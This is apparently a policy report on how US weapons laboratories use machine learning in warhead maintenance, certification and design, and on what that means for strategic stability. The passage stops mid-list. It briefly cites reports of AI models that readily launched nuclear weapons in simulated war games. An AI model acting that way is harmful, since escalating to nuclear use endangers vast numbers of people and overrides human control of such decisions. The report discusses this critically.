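# Machine learning in nuclear stockpile management and strategic stability

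## How warheads are kept reliable without explosive tests

Nuclear stockpile management means keeping a country's nuclear warheads safe, secure and able to function, from assembly to dismantlement. The United States has done this since 1992 without setting off a nuclear explosion. Its weapons laboratories rely on old test records, computer simulation, smaller experiments and the judgement of specialists. They now also use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They use it to speed up simulations, inspect parts, explore designs and improve production.

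Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little reason to attack first or to outbuild each other. It depends partly on what each government believes about its own warheads and the other side's, so a change in how laboratories maintain and design warheads can affect it. Analysts disagree about whether such changes strengthen or weaken stability. This report uses "warhead work" to mean maintaining, assessing, designing and producing warheads, which is separate from deciding whether to use them.

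### The life of a warhead

In the United States, the Department of Defense operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines and sets the military requirements. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, is responsible for the warheads. Contractors with about 59,000 employees run its eight sites, according to the Government Accountability Office's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026). *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes how the work is divided. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories design the nuclear explosive part of a warhead, and the Sandia laboratory designs the parts that arm, fuze and fire it. Factories supply the non-nuclear components from Kansas City, the uranium parts from Tennessee and the tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen) from South Carolina.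 The Pantex plant in Texas assembles the warheads.

The warhead then passes to the military and may stay there for decades. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) acknowledges that many US warheads are older than their designers intended. Some parts wear out on a known schedule, and NNSA replaces these limited-life components at fixed intervals. They include power sources, neutron generators, and the reservoirs that hold tritium, which need replacing because tritium decays.

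Other changes are harder to foresee, and NNSA looks for them through surveillance, in which it regularly withdraws, inspects and tests sample warheads and parts. Technicians take a sample warhead apart and record anything abnormal. They rebuild some samples as flight-test units, keeping selected non-nuclear parts, replacing the nuclear materials with stand-ins, and adding instruments that transmit data. The Air Force or Navy then flies each unit on the type of missile or aircraft that carries the warhead. Laboratories test other parts, sometimes destroying them. If an anomaly might affect safety or performance, NNSA opens an investigation, which can take several years.

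The laboratories use these results in a yearly assessment of the stockpile. Each of the three laboratory directors independently reviews the warheads their laboratory is responsible for, specialists from the other laboratories critique the work, and the commander of US Strategic Command adds a separate judgement. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense endorse the combined report and send it to the President. Before a warhead enters service, it must be certified, which is a formal judgement that its design will work as required. The yearly assessment is a check on whether the grounds for that certification still hold. In the 28th cycle, which NNSA completed in fiscal year 2024, the directors found the stockpile safe, secure and effective and saw no problem that required an explosive test.

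When small repairs cannot address ageing or new military requirements, NNSA refurbishes or replaces the warhead. A life extension programme renews worn parts so that an existing type can serve longer. An alteration changes parts without changing what the weapon can do, while a modification changes its capabilities. A new warhead goes through the whole sequence of study, development and production, which the United States did not carry out in full for decades after the Cold War. The W93, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, is the first to follow the revived procedure. NNSA plans to base its main nuclear components on designs proven in earlier explosive tests, and to certify it without a new one. Workers dismantle retired warheads and recover components and materials, some of which go into other warheads.

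The balance among these activities is shifting. NNSA is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). While defending a request for $27.4 billion in April 2026, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams told Congress that the agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on production (Williams, 2026). The methods used to confirm that old, unchanged warheads are reliable now also have to work for new parts, materials and manufacturing processes.

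### Why the explosions stopped

Between 1945 and 1992 the United States set off 1,054 nuclear test explosions, by its own count, 928 of them in Nevada (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, 2025). The end of the Cold War removed much of the demand for improved warheads. The Soviet Union stopped testing in October 1990 and France in April 1992, which added to the pressure in Congress to stop U.S. tests, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). In August 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26, against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush, to suspend tests for nine months and end them after 1996. The *Los Angeles Times* called the majority veto-proof in *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. Bush signed the measure into law.

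Critics of the halt mainly raised safety concerns. In the debate, printed in the *Congressional Record* under *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992), Senator Johnston of Louisiana objected that most US warheads lacked explosives that resist accidental detonation and plutonium cores that withstand fire. He also entered a list of 32 nuclear weapons accidents into the record. The law partly addressed these concerns by allowing up to twelve US tests between 1993 and 1996, to improve safety and confirm reliability, and three more with the United Kingdom, as the White House explained in *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Testing and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993).

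President Bill Clinton never used the allowance. Clinton granted that tests would bring some benefits for safety and reliability, but judged that they would lead other countries to resume testing and would undercut US efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2005). In July 1993, Clinton promised to explore "other means" of keeping confidence in the weapons (Clinton (1993), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). Two years later, Clinton cited an assurance from the laboratory directors that a science programme could maintain that confidence under a permanent test ban, according to the White House's *Statement by the President on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. As part of the commitment to a ban, Clinton also ordered yearly reporting and certification of the warheads (Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents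 of the United States*).

The long halt in US explosive testing is now a voluntary policy. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, and the treaty has never entered into force. The prohibition in the 1992 law was to lapse if a foreign state tested after September 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. President Trump's statements of October and November 2025 put the voluntary policy in some doubt.

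### What took the place of testing

An explosive test gave direct evidence about one device on the day it was tested. Stockpile stewardship, the US programme that keeps warheads safe and reliable without such tests, has to rely on less direct evidence. The U.S. Code section *Nuclear weapons stockpile stewardship, management, and responsiveness plan* requires NNSA to submit a strategy for doing so with "science-based tools" and to report on its readiness to resume testing.

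Laboratories rely mainly on simulation codes, which combine mathematical models of the physics with measured properties of materials. Staff adjust the codes until they reproduce selected results from past explosive tests, then use new experiments to check particular parts. In a hydrodynamic experiment, high pressure and shock make a stand-in for plutonium flow like a liquid. A subcritical experiment compresses real plutonium with explosives but stops short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had carried out 34 of these by May 2024. Other machines, including the lasers of the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, reproduce the temperatures and pressures of an exploding weapon in a tiny sample.

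Specialists must still decide which old tests are relevant, which physical effects matter and how far to trust a code. *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, a National Academies review requested by Congress, found this system sound but dependent on expert judgement, and therefore on keeping good weapon designers at the laboratories. Data are also scarcest where they would be most useful. The review noted that testers had seldom run explosions close to the point at which a weapon would fail, and that experiments above ground cover only a small part of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion.

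### Margin and uncertainty

Since 2001 the laboratories have organised much of this evidence around two quantities. The margin, M, is the distance between a warhead's expected performance and the minimum it needs. The uncertainty, U, is the possible error in the estimate of that distance. NNSA calls the ratio M/U the confidence factor.

Invented numbers make the idea plain. Suppose that some part of a warhead must score at least 90 on an arbitrary scale, and that engineers expect it to score 100. The margin is 10. Suppose also that they know the expected score to within 3 points and the required score to within 1. Adding the two gives U = 4, and

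M/U = 10/4 = 2.5.

A ratio of margin to uncertainty well above 1 supports confidence in a part. If the ratio is close to 1, the part needs careful examination, because the errors in the estimate could be as large as the margin. In an example from the National Academies, a detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts, the uncertainty is 15 volts, and the ratio is about 3.3.

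If the invented part ages and its expected score drops to 96, the margin falls to 6 and the ratio to 1.5. NNSA could restore the old margin by replacing the part. Alternatively, the laboratories could study the ageing more closely and, if the results justify it, cut the uncertainty from 4 to 2.4, which would return the ratio to 2.5 without any change to the warhead. This is legitimate, and much of stewardship consists of it, but an overconfident estimate of U improves the ratio just as effectively as real knowledge does.

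Estimating U is the hard part. Some uncertainty comes from ignorance, such as a missing physical effect or an error in the code, and research can reduce it. Some comes from real variation between manufactured parts. The ratio also depends on how the errors are combined. If the errors of 3 and 1 in the example were random and independent, a statistician would normally combine them as √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, and the ratio would rise from 2.5 to about 3.2 with the same part and the same data. A real warhead has many such thresholds in sequence, and a weak result at one can change the threshold at the next, so no single ratio sums up a weapon. The National Academies observe that US missile warheads have smaller ratios than the heavy B83 bomb because their designers had to get the most explosive power out of little weight and space.

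### The terms of machine learning

To find out how much an uncertain input matters, analysts run a simulation many times with slightly different settings and look at the spread of the results. Repeating a detailed simulation takes a lot of computing time, which machine learning can reduce. Suppose one run takes ten hours. The laboratory makes a thousand runs and keeps the inputs and results as training data, the examples from which a program learns. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the recorded results. The resulting surrogate model, a fast learned model that imitates a slow physics simulation, can produce a result in a fraction of a second. Because it imitates the simulation rather than the warhead itself, it also reproduces the simulation's errors.

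Training data can also be X-ray images of parts that inspectors have marked as sound or defective, or readings from factory machines. A digital twin is a computer model of one object, which engineers update with measurements of that object. It may or may not contain learned components. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which also enables it to answer questions and write computer code. An agent is a language model that carries out multi-step work by calling tools such as simulation codes. It might choose inputs, start a simulation, process the output and set up the next run, while a person checks every step or only the end result.

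The difference between interpolation and extrapolation matters a great deal for warheads. Suppose a model of the detonator is trained only on voltages from 120 to 180, at all of which the detonator fired. A prediction for 150 volts is interpolation, since it lies within the range of the examples. A prediction for 95 volts is extrapolation. The data contain no sign that the detonator stops working near 100 volts, so the model may well predict success. Interpolation can also fail if the detonator's behaviour changes abruptly in a gap between examples, but the neighbouring data give some protection.

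Human designers faced the same difficulty long before machine learning. The National Academies concluded that a new warhead could in principle be certified without a nuclear test if its design were close enough to tested designs, and they urged the laboratories to find ways to measure that closeness. This is easy for a single quantity such as a voltage, but a warhead differs from the tested designs it is based on in materials, age, manufacturing and shape all at once. Each of these can be well within the tested range even if the combination has never been tested in a nuclear explosion.

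### Stability, verification and command

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It breaks down if, for example, each government thinks a surprise attack would destroy most of the other's weapons, because waiting then looks more dangerous than attacking. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong reason to enlarge or improve its arsenal in response to the other. A single step can help one and harm the other. A country that moves its warheads onto submarines, which are very hard for an enemy to find, has less reason to fire early in a crisis, but its rival may respond by building more weapons.

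Agreements can restrain such competition if the parties can verify compliance through inspection, monitoring or data exchange. Distant instruments record the shaking from a large underground explosion, but it is harder to establish whether a very small one has occurred. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department has maintained since 2019 that Russia has conducted experiments with some nuclear yield, and complains of a lack of transparency in both Russia and China. Computer simulations produce no seismic signal for instruments to record.

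Nuclear command and control comprises the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and order their use. Warhead work affects whether a weapon would function if someone gave that order, but plays no part in giving it. A false warning of attack can pressure leaders to make a decision within minutes, while a mistaken warhead assessment goes through months of review. If reviewers miss the mistake, the harm comes slowly, because the government has too much or too little confidence in its weapons.

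## What the United States has disclosed about AI in warhead work

NNSA assesses its warheads on classified networks, so outsiders cannot directly see how much that work uses machine learning. They depend on strategies, press releases, budget requests and a few interviews, nearly all from people who run or pay for the programmes. These sources often mix plans with achievements. The Department of Energy's undated web page *AI* says that surrogate models "are dramatically speeding up" simulations of the stockpile, then that NNSA "is exploring" AI for the rest of a weapon's life, from finding materials to surveillance.

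The United States has disclosed many intentions to use AI in warhead work, in the form of plans and funding requests. It has also disclosed some demonstrations, in which a tool worked in a trial but may not have been used since. The best evidence of routine use, where staff rely on a tool in their ordinary work, concerns general-purpose language models, and it shows little about what weapons staff ask them.

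### The 2023 strategy

NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing programme writes the simulation codes and buys the supercomputers that stewardship depends on. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben et al., 2023), written by staff at the three weapons laboratories and NNSA, sets out how the programme planned to adopt AI over the following decade. It divides a warhead's life into four phases and proposes uses for AI in each.

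In discovery, machine learning models would predict the properties of new materials, such as high explosives that are safer to handle. In design, they would let specialists explore many more options and adjust parts for cost, reliability, lifetime and ease of manufacture, partly by using surrogate models. In manufacturing and certification, software would compare test data with simulations and screen parts for defects. In maintenance and surveillance, it would compare inspection data with digital twins and help staff trace the cause of a defect.

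The strategy described almost all of this in conditional terms. AI "will be evaluated" for speeding up design and production, and NNSA "could employ" automatic defect screening. The exceptions were several exploratory projects the programme had already funded, and surrogate models that had run far faster than full simulations. The strategy is therefore good evidence of NNSA's aims in 2023 but weak evidence of what it was doing at the time.

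Ahrens and colleagues were also fairly frank about the obstacles. They estimated that a good model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training examples, but the laboratories have few full-scale experiments and a limited number of old explosive tests. They proposed filling the gap with simulated data and building known physical laws into the models so that the models could learn from fewer examples. They also acknowledged that industry does not check its models as rigorously as warhead work requires. Until researchers solved the problems of trust, they wrote, the programme would have to restrict AI to validated solutions or keep a person in the workflow for high-consequence decisions.

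Some of the strategy's ambitions are hard to reconcile with that caution. One was to reduce the design margins in the specifications for the conditions a weapon must withstand, before experimental data are available. That could save weight or money, but it would mean relying on a prediction when there is the least data to check it against. Another expected outcome was "outpacing competitor-nation programs", so the strategy's purpose was partly competitive from the start.

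For fiscal year 2024, the programme planned to tune language models on classified data and produce a knowledge assistant for weapon designers, mainly to help new staff learn from earlier work. Los Alamos later took a different approach, buying a language model that a company had already trained and putting it on a classified network.

### Language models at the laboratories

In May 2024, Sandia became the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to give employees a large language model, according to Sandia Lab News. Sandia runs its own copy of ChatGPT in a cloud account it controls. The tool is in general use, and staff may ask it sensitive questions as long as the questions are unclassified, a restriction that keeps classified warhead data out of it.

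Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January that it would install OpenAI's "o-series" models on Venado, a supercomputer built in 2024, and then move the machine to a classified network. The o-series are reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share the models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that about 15,000 scientists planned to use them.

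Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved to the classified network earlier in the year and, by 28 August, was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Most of its use on warheads was still to come. The laboratory wrote that Venado "will be used" for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages. The announcement also included work on protection against biological threats, so not all of the machine's use would be for warheads.

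In the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the agency, said it was using its computers to support AI by analysing diagnostic data, optimising experimental designs and improving the running of its facilities. The statement describes current use but is very general, and Robbins did not attribute these activities to the OpenAI models.

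The fullest outside account is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which the journalist Joshua Keating published in April 2026 after visiting Los Alamos in January. In May 2025, OpenAI staff and armed guards brought the model's weights to the laboratory in locked metal cases. Anyone with a copy of the weights, which are the numbers set during training, can run the model without connecting to OpenAI. The laboratory's computers have no link to the wider internet. Staff type questions at their desks, much as the public does with ChatGPT.

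Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating that demand was immediately overwhelming and added, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." This is the strongest public testimony to routine use at a weapons laboratory, but Grider may have been talking about open science, weapons research, or both. Keating reports the remark just before explaining that Venado at first served a wide range of scientific research and moved to the secure network only later.

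Two other passages in the article could easily mislead readers. Grider spoke of giving a simulated weapon a "disease" and blowing it up a thousand different ways. Supercomputers do this with physics codes, and laboratories ran such simulations long before they had language models. Vox also concluded that the chatbot now had access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. Yet Grider showed Keating magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network. A model on a classified network can receive classified questions and documents, but that does not mean it can reach all the laboratory's information or that it runs the weapon codes.

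Officials were more tentative about AI's results than about its popularity. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, asked whether AI might help find a high explosive that would not react if someone dropped it, or components that are cheaper and safer to make. These hopes closely match the 2023 strategy. Earl Lawrence, the office's chief scientist, was concerned that AI is taking over routine work through which junior scientists used to learn their trade, and he thought the laboratory would have to be deliberate about training the next generation. Because stewardship depends on expert judgement, losing that training could matter more at a weapons laboratory than in most workplaces.

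Keating, a visiting reporter, could not test any of this because officials did not let him question the model. The article discloses that Vox's parent company has a partnership agreement with OpenAI.

### What David Beck told the Senate

In October 2025, the Washington Times (2025) reported that David Beck, the nominee to run NNSA's warhead programmes, had told senators in written answers that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernise all current warheads in the stockpile. If true, this would be the most important statement in the public record.

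Beck's answers do not support the newspaper's claim. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for David Beck*, he wrote, "I understand that NNSA is already leveraging artificial intelligence to execute its missions". He expected AI to become indispensable, and named material discovery, design optimisation and advanced manufacturing as areas where it can help. He did not write that NNSA uses AI on every warhead, or on any particular one. His list of seven modernisation programmes, given in answer to a separate question about the stockpile plan, does not mention AI. The newspaper may have combined the two answers.

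Beck was also not in a position to know. He had last worked at NNSA in 2004 and based his descriptions of individual warhead programmes on public information. When senators asked whether NNSA was developing such technology effectively compared with adversaries, he said he was "not privy" to its activities. His wording also follows what NNSA had already published. Robbins had reported in August that the agency was analysing diagnostic data, optimising experimental designs and improving its facilities, but Beck wrote only that AI "could" do these things.

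The answers therefore confirm, second-hand, that NNSA used AI. ExchangeMonitor's *Beck confirmed as deputy administrator for defense programs* reports that the Senate later approved the appointment. The same statements would be stronger evidence if Beck made them in office, but they still wouldn't establish which warheads AI affects, or how.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up research with AI, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The plan is to connect the government's supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and scientific data in one platform, with the stated goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. A week later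 NNSA asked AI companies what they could offer for its critical operations, as described in Defense Daily's *NNSA Requests Information On AI capabilities In National Security*, but the request did not commit it to buy anything.

In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the mission to tackle, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). Seven concern nuclear weapons and national security. Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* describes these seven, three of which are about nuclear security rather than warheads: detecting and responding to nuclear or radiological attacks, tracing the origin of radioactive material after an incident, and spotting illicit nuclear activity abroad.

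The other four challenges do concern warhead work. In one, AI would search the department's archive of old weapon tests and experiments, some of which survives only as handwritten notes, paper files or photographic film. In another, an automated system would schedule experiments, adjust them while they run and check the instruments. These experiments would include the hydrodynamic ones that large X-ray machines film at Los Alamos. A third would use AI in safety planning at hazardous production sites to remove delays. The last would improve the handover between the teams that design weapons and the plants that build them, to speed up weapon modernisation.

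All four are intentions, but they show which delays the department wants to remove. These delays come as much from paperwork, scheduling and communication as from physics. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, told Scientific American that AI is "just another way of doing computers" and could therefore apply to everything in weapons. He added that nobody in government was proposing to let AI decide whether to launch. Los Alamos, Livermore and the department's headquarters did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

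According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL*, its researchers built a camera system that measures 3D-printed parts layer by layer during printing, and tried it on a production-scale component too large for ordinary CT scanning (three-dimensional X-ray imaging). They also developed agents that set up, run and repair programs on large computers under human supervision. Livermore worked with other sites on Aires Tide, a demonstration of new ways to design flight-test vehicles, and presented it as an early example of Genesis in practice. Livermore does not identify the large printed component as a warhead part, and its ten first-phase Genesis projects are mostly open science, in fields such as fusion, biology and materials.

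In July 2026, NNSA was still describing its part of the mission as future work. ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026) reports that Energy Department under secretary Darío Gil said the agency will pair shared AI infrastructure with research challenges specific to its mission.

### Money and machines

Officials have to explain in budget documents what they will do with the money, and Congress can hold them to it. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $115 million from Public Law 119-21, the tax and spending act of July 2025, "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI". The department assigned this money to Advanced Simulation and Computing, on top of that programme's regular budget. The act gave NNSA $3.9 billion in all, including $400 million for the warhead of a sea-launched cruise missile.

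The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* adds up AI spending across the whole department. The two documents together give these figures, in millions of dollars:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weapons activities | 19,293 | 20,378 | 27,441 |
| Advanced Simulation and Computing | 850.0 | 866.0 | 909.8 |
| AI and machine learning within weapons activities | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |

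The AI line covers AI anywhere in the weapons budget, including commercial AI tools bought for administration. Because that budget also pays for guards, transport and buildings, the AI line is not simply part of the computing line. It is unclear whether AI spending is rising, because the table of AI spending has no separate column for the $115 million. If officials counted that sum in 2026, regular AI spending that year was about $105 million, and the 2027 request would raise it by roughly half. If they did not, the request is a cut of about a quarter.

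On either reading, AI accounts for about 0.6 percent of the weapons budget requested for 2027. That share is a poor measure of AI's influence, since a surrogate model can cost little and still affect a major design choice. Weapons scientists may also benefit from the $1.2 billion the department requested outside the weapons budget for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would pay for several AI supercomputers and the Genesis Mission.

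The computing programme now has a subprogramme called Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Security. Its aims are to build secure AI infrastructure, speed up design, manufacturing and certification, help discover materials for the stockpile, and provide dedicated AI computers at the necessary classification levels. The Department of Energy wrote that the requested increase would support a second year of high-priority pilot projects, and that "several capabilities will be transitioned into early production use".

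That sentence is probably the best single guide to the work's progress. "Production" here seems to mean regular operation, as it usually does in computing, rather than manufacturing. So when the department wrote its budget request, its priority AI projects for the stockpile were still pilots, and it expected to put some of them into early regular service in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. The request does not show whether this has happened.

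NNSA's Engineering programme plans to keep piloting digital twins and to assess whether they can predict the lifetime of individual weapon components. It also wants AI tools to index weapons documents on paper, film and microfiche. The computing programme intends to support AI analysis of data used in certification, such as CT scans of pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. This is the most specific link between AI and certification in these documents, but it is unclear from them whether the software would highlight features for an inspector or make the judgement itself.

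New computers at Los Alamos will come later than some reports suggested. Vox expected two machines, Mission and Vision, to start work in summer 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. The laboratory needed them partly because moving Venado to the secure network had cut off open research projects. But the National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026), published that July, describes plans for a first server to arrive that summer for testing, with full deployment expected in 2027 and 2028. The agency chose the hardware to run both conventional simulations and AI agents. Williams, its administrator, predicted that such tools would cut discovery time "from months to minutes", but the announcement gives no measurement to support this.

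### What remains undisclosed

Officials usually name broad categories of work, such as analysing diagnostic data, rather than specific tasks. That phrase could describe either a program that removes noise from an X-ray image before a specialist reads it or one that decides whether the image shows a defect. A mistake by the second program is much more likely to end up in an assessment of the stockpile.

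The 2023 strategy, the Venado announcements and Beck's answers also do not link any AI tool to a specific type of warhead. A tool may be well supported by data for an old design that was detonated in several tests, but poorly supported for the W93, which will contain new parts and materials. Outsiders cannot tell which case applies without knowing which warheads NNSA uses the tool on.

The public disclosures also lack error rates. For a program that screens parts, the useful numbers are the share of real defects it misses and the share of sound parts it rejects. For a language model, they are how often its answers about weapons physics are wrong and how often staff notice. Ahrens and colleagues came closest to giving an error rate when they wrote that surrogate models lose only a little accuracy, but they gave no figure. Los Alamos published no error rates for o3 when it announced that the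 model was running. Some of these numbers may be impossible to release without revealing facts about the weapons, though a miss rate on harmless test parts would reveal very little.

The rules for certification are only slightly clearer. The strategy's restriction to validated solutions or human involvement was meant to last until researchers had dealt with the problems of trust, but the strategy includes no test for deciding when that has happened. The Venado announcements do not mention the restriction, while faster certification is now an official aim of the AI subprogramme. Human involvement is also a loose standard, because it could cover anything from repeating an AI result with a full physics simulation to a tired specialist's approval on a screen, which may not be a real check.

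As for independent evaluation, Ahrens and colleagues thanked members of a 2023 study committee of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, for reviewing the strategy, but did not include the committee's comments. The committee also reviewed a plan, which is different from testing a working tool. The computing programme pays for checks on whether its codes match real observations, but it also develops those codes. Classified evaluations may exist, and the yearly stockpile assessment already includes criticism from specialists at other laboratories. That criticism is most valuable when the critics reach their views independently. All three weapons laboratories now have access to the same OpenAI model on Venado, so specialists on both sides of a review could make the same mistake if they consult it.

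## Three views of what AI in warhead work does to stability

Without published error rates for NNSA's AI tools, people outside the laboratories have to argue about stability from assumptions about rivals, computers and the weapons themselves. NNSA's leaders expect AI to strengthen deterrence. Other specialists regard AI as a further step in computing and would judge each use separately. They worry more about its use in launch decisions than in laboratories. Writers at arms control and AI safety organisations tend to see added risk throughout the nuclear field. These positions overlap, and some of the best-known warnings about nuclear AI do not concern warheads.

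### The case that AI strengthens deterrence

NNSA's administrator made this case in September 2026 in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026). He starts with a problem that predates AI. Governments want a weapons complex that can react quickly to an unexpected threat, but thermonuclear warheads take years to develop because their engineering leaves so little room for error. A rival that fields a new kind of nuclear weapon may therefore keep its advantage for a long time.

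Kim Budil, the director of Livermore, explains why this matters more now in a chapter of *From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025). China's build-up means the United States has to deter two major nuclear rivals at once and reassure its allies in Asia. Advanced technology has also spread, so the United States no longer has a clear lead in most of the relevant fields. Brad Roberts, who edited the collection, cites a 2023 report by a commission on US strategic posture. He takes its central finding to be that the country is meeting these challenges with a slimmed-down version of an arsenal designed in the mid-twentieth century.

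Set out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. A rival has a reason to develop a new nuclear weapon if it expects to enjoy an advantage before the United States can respond.
2. The length of that advantage depends on how quickly the United States can design, certify and build a response.
3. AI, combined with 3D printing and other new manufacturing methods, can greatly shorten that time.
4. Rivals will see this and conclude that the advantage is not worth the cost.
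5. AI that helps to design and build warheads has no part in decisions to use them, so it does not bring the danger that people fear most.
6. AI in warhead work therefore strengthens deterrence.

Williams states the third, fourth and fifth steps more or less directly, and needs the first two to reach the conclusion. Suppose, as an invented example, that the United States would need 12 years to answer a rival's new weapon, and that the rival would pay for the weapon if it gave more than eight years of advantage. The rival would go ahead, but not if the United States could respond in four years. The United States need not build anything to get this result, as long as the rival believes a four-year response is possible.

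This is roughly what Williams means when he writes that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China but not an arms race. In an arms race, each side adds weapons because the other has done so, whereas in a capabilities race, as he describes it, the sides compete mainly in advanced science and manufacturing. He is in effect claiming a gain in arms-race stability. But besides holding the capacity in reserve, he wants NNSA to devise weapons beyond those it already plans, soon enough to influence what adversaries decide.

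Williams relies heavily on the distinction between building nuclear weapons and using them. He accepts that people are uneasy about combining AI with nuclear weapons, and cites reports of AI models that readily launched nuclear weapons in simulated war games. He answers that only the President can decide to use the weapons, while AI in design and production supports experts who remain accountable for the result. He also addresses the fear that a design tool could help others. The commercial model that NNSA used for Aires Tide, its demonstration flight-test vehicle, has guardrails configured for national security work. When the model runs on classified computers with no outside connection, only the US government sees what it produces.

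Budil adds a second mechanism, in which the laboratories could make regular smaller improvements instead of replacing whole systems every few decades. This would keep specialists in practice and suppliers in business. Simulation can also keep a programme moving when other work is delayed. When delays to the new Sentinel missile threatened the flight tests of its warhead, the W87-1, Livermore and Sandia combined simulations, other test platforms and radiation data from fusion experiments. She writes that this will put off the need for full-scale flight tests by several years. Budil credits simulation and experiment for this, not AI. She gives AI a more specific role in controlling manufacturing, aimed at producing parts that specialists can certify with high confidence.

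So the case is about reliability as well as speed. A government that knows its warheads well has less reason to keep spares as insurance or to consider an explosive test. Roberts expects a more agile weapons complex to pay "important dividends for deterrence, assurance, strategic stability, and peace". Roberts, Budil and Williams all work for the complex they want to improve. They may still be right, but their descriptions of what the complex can already do need outside support.

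Supporters of AI in warhead work differ in how they describe its goal. According to The Washington Times, David Beck told senators that AI can give NNSA "a continued advantage over U.S. adversaries" in designing and making nuclear weapons. Williams, by contrast, writes of discouraging rivals from seeking an advantage. A listener in Moscow or Beijing could easily take the two statements as the same policy.

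### The case for judging each use separately

Computing and nuclear weapons have developed together since 1943, when, according to Vox, the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman arranged a contest between people and machines at Los Alamos. Given that history, AI looks less like a break with the past. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator, told Vox that it's "just more math."

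Herbert Lin, the Stanford researcher who called AI "just another way of doing computers", develops that view in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025). He argues that "AI in nuclear weapons" is too broad to approve or reject as a whole, because AI could be used almost anywhere in the nuclear enterprise, meaning the weapons, the vehicles that carry them and the systems that control them. The risk depends on the particular program and the job it does.

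In slides presented in November 2025 to Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear dangers, Lin describes uses of AI that range from the clearly benign, such as spell-checking emails at US Strategic Command, to the clearly bad, such as giving ChatGPT the launch codes (Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). He thinks many of the uses in between are harmless or improve human control, while a narrow set are foolish and potentially catastrophic. He cannot place others because nobody knows enough about them. He wants people to examine the nuclear enterprise in this way, including the design, production, certification and upkeep of warheads.

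Lin has four reservations about machine learning. People usually cannot follow how an advanced learned model reaches its answer. Such a model finds correlations, which do not by themselves explain causes. Bad training data lead to bad results, which people can recognise only if they have something to check them against. A model also cannot supply facts that nobody has observed. All four limits matter for US warheads because the United States no longer tests them with nuclear explosions.

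He proposes five principles. People should remain the most important part of nuclear command and control. He prefers the phrase "meaningful human control" to "human in the loop", because a leader who sees only what an AI system provides is technically in the loop but has no independent basis for a decision. Analysts should also assess AI in command and control together with a country's forces and doctrine. Missiles in fixed silos, for example, are vulnerable to a first strike, which creates pressure to launch them on a warning that may be false. Governments should not count on international agreements to restrict AI, since nobody could verify them, but they can reduce the risks of their own use through self-restraint. Finally, AI can sometimes improve human control, for instance by flagging troubling information about staff with access to nuclear weapons for a person to investigate.

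Most of this concerns command. Self-restraint carries over most easily to warheads, because Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The more of them it meets, the better the case for it. His own trial scoring covers command functions but not warhead work, where the conditions give a mixed answer:

- **The stakes are low.** They are if workers replace a part slightly too early, but not if a laboratory has to judge whether every warhead of one type will work.
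- **Industry does something similar.** Manufacturers use AI to inspect parts and predict when machines will need repair, but no company has to predict a nuclear explosion.
- **People have time to review the output.** Warhead assessments take months, so most uses meet this condition.
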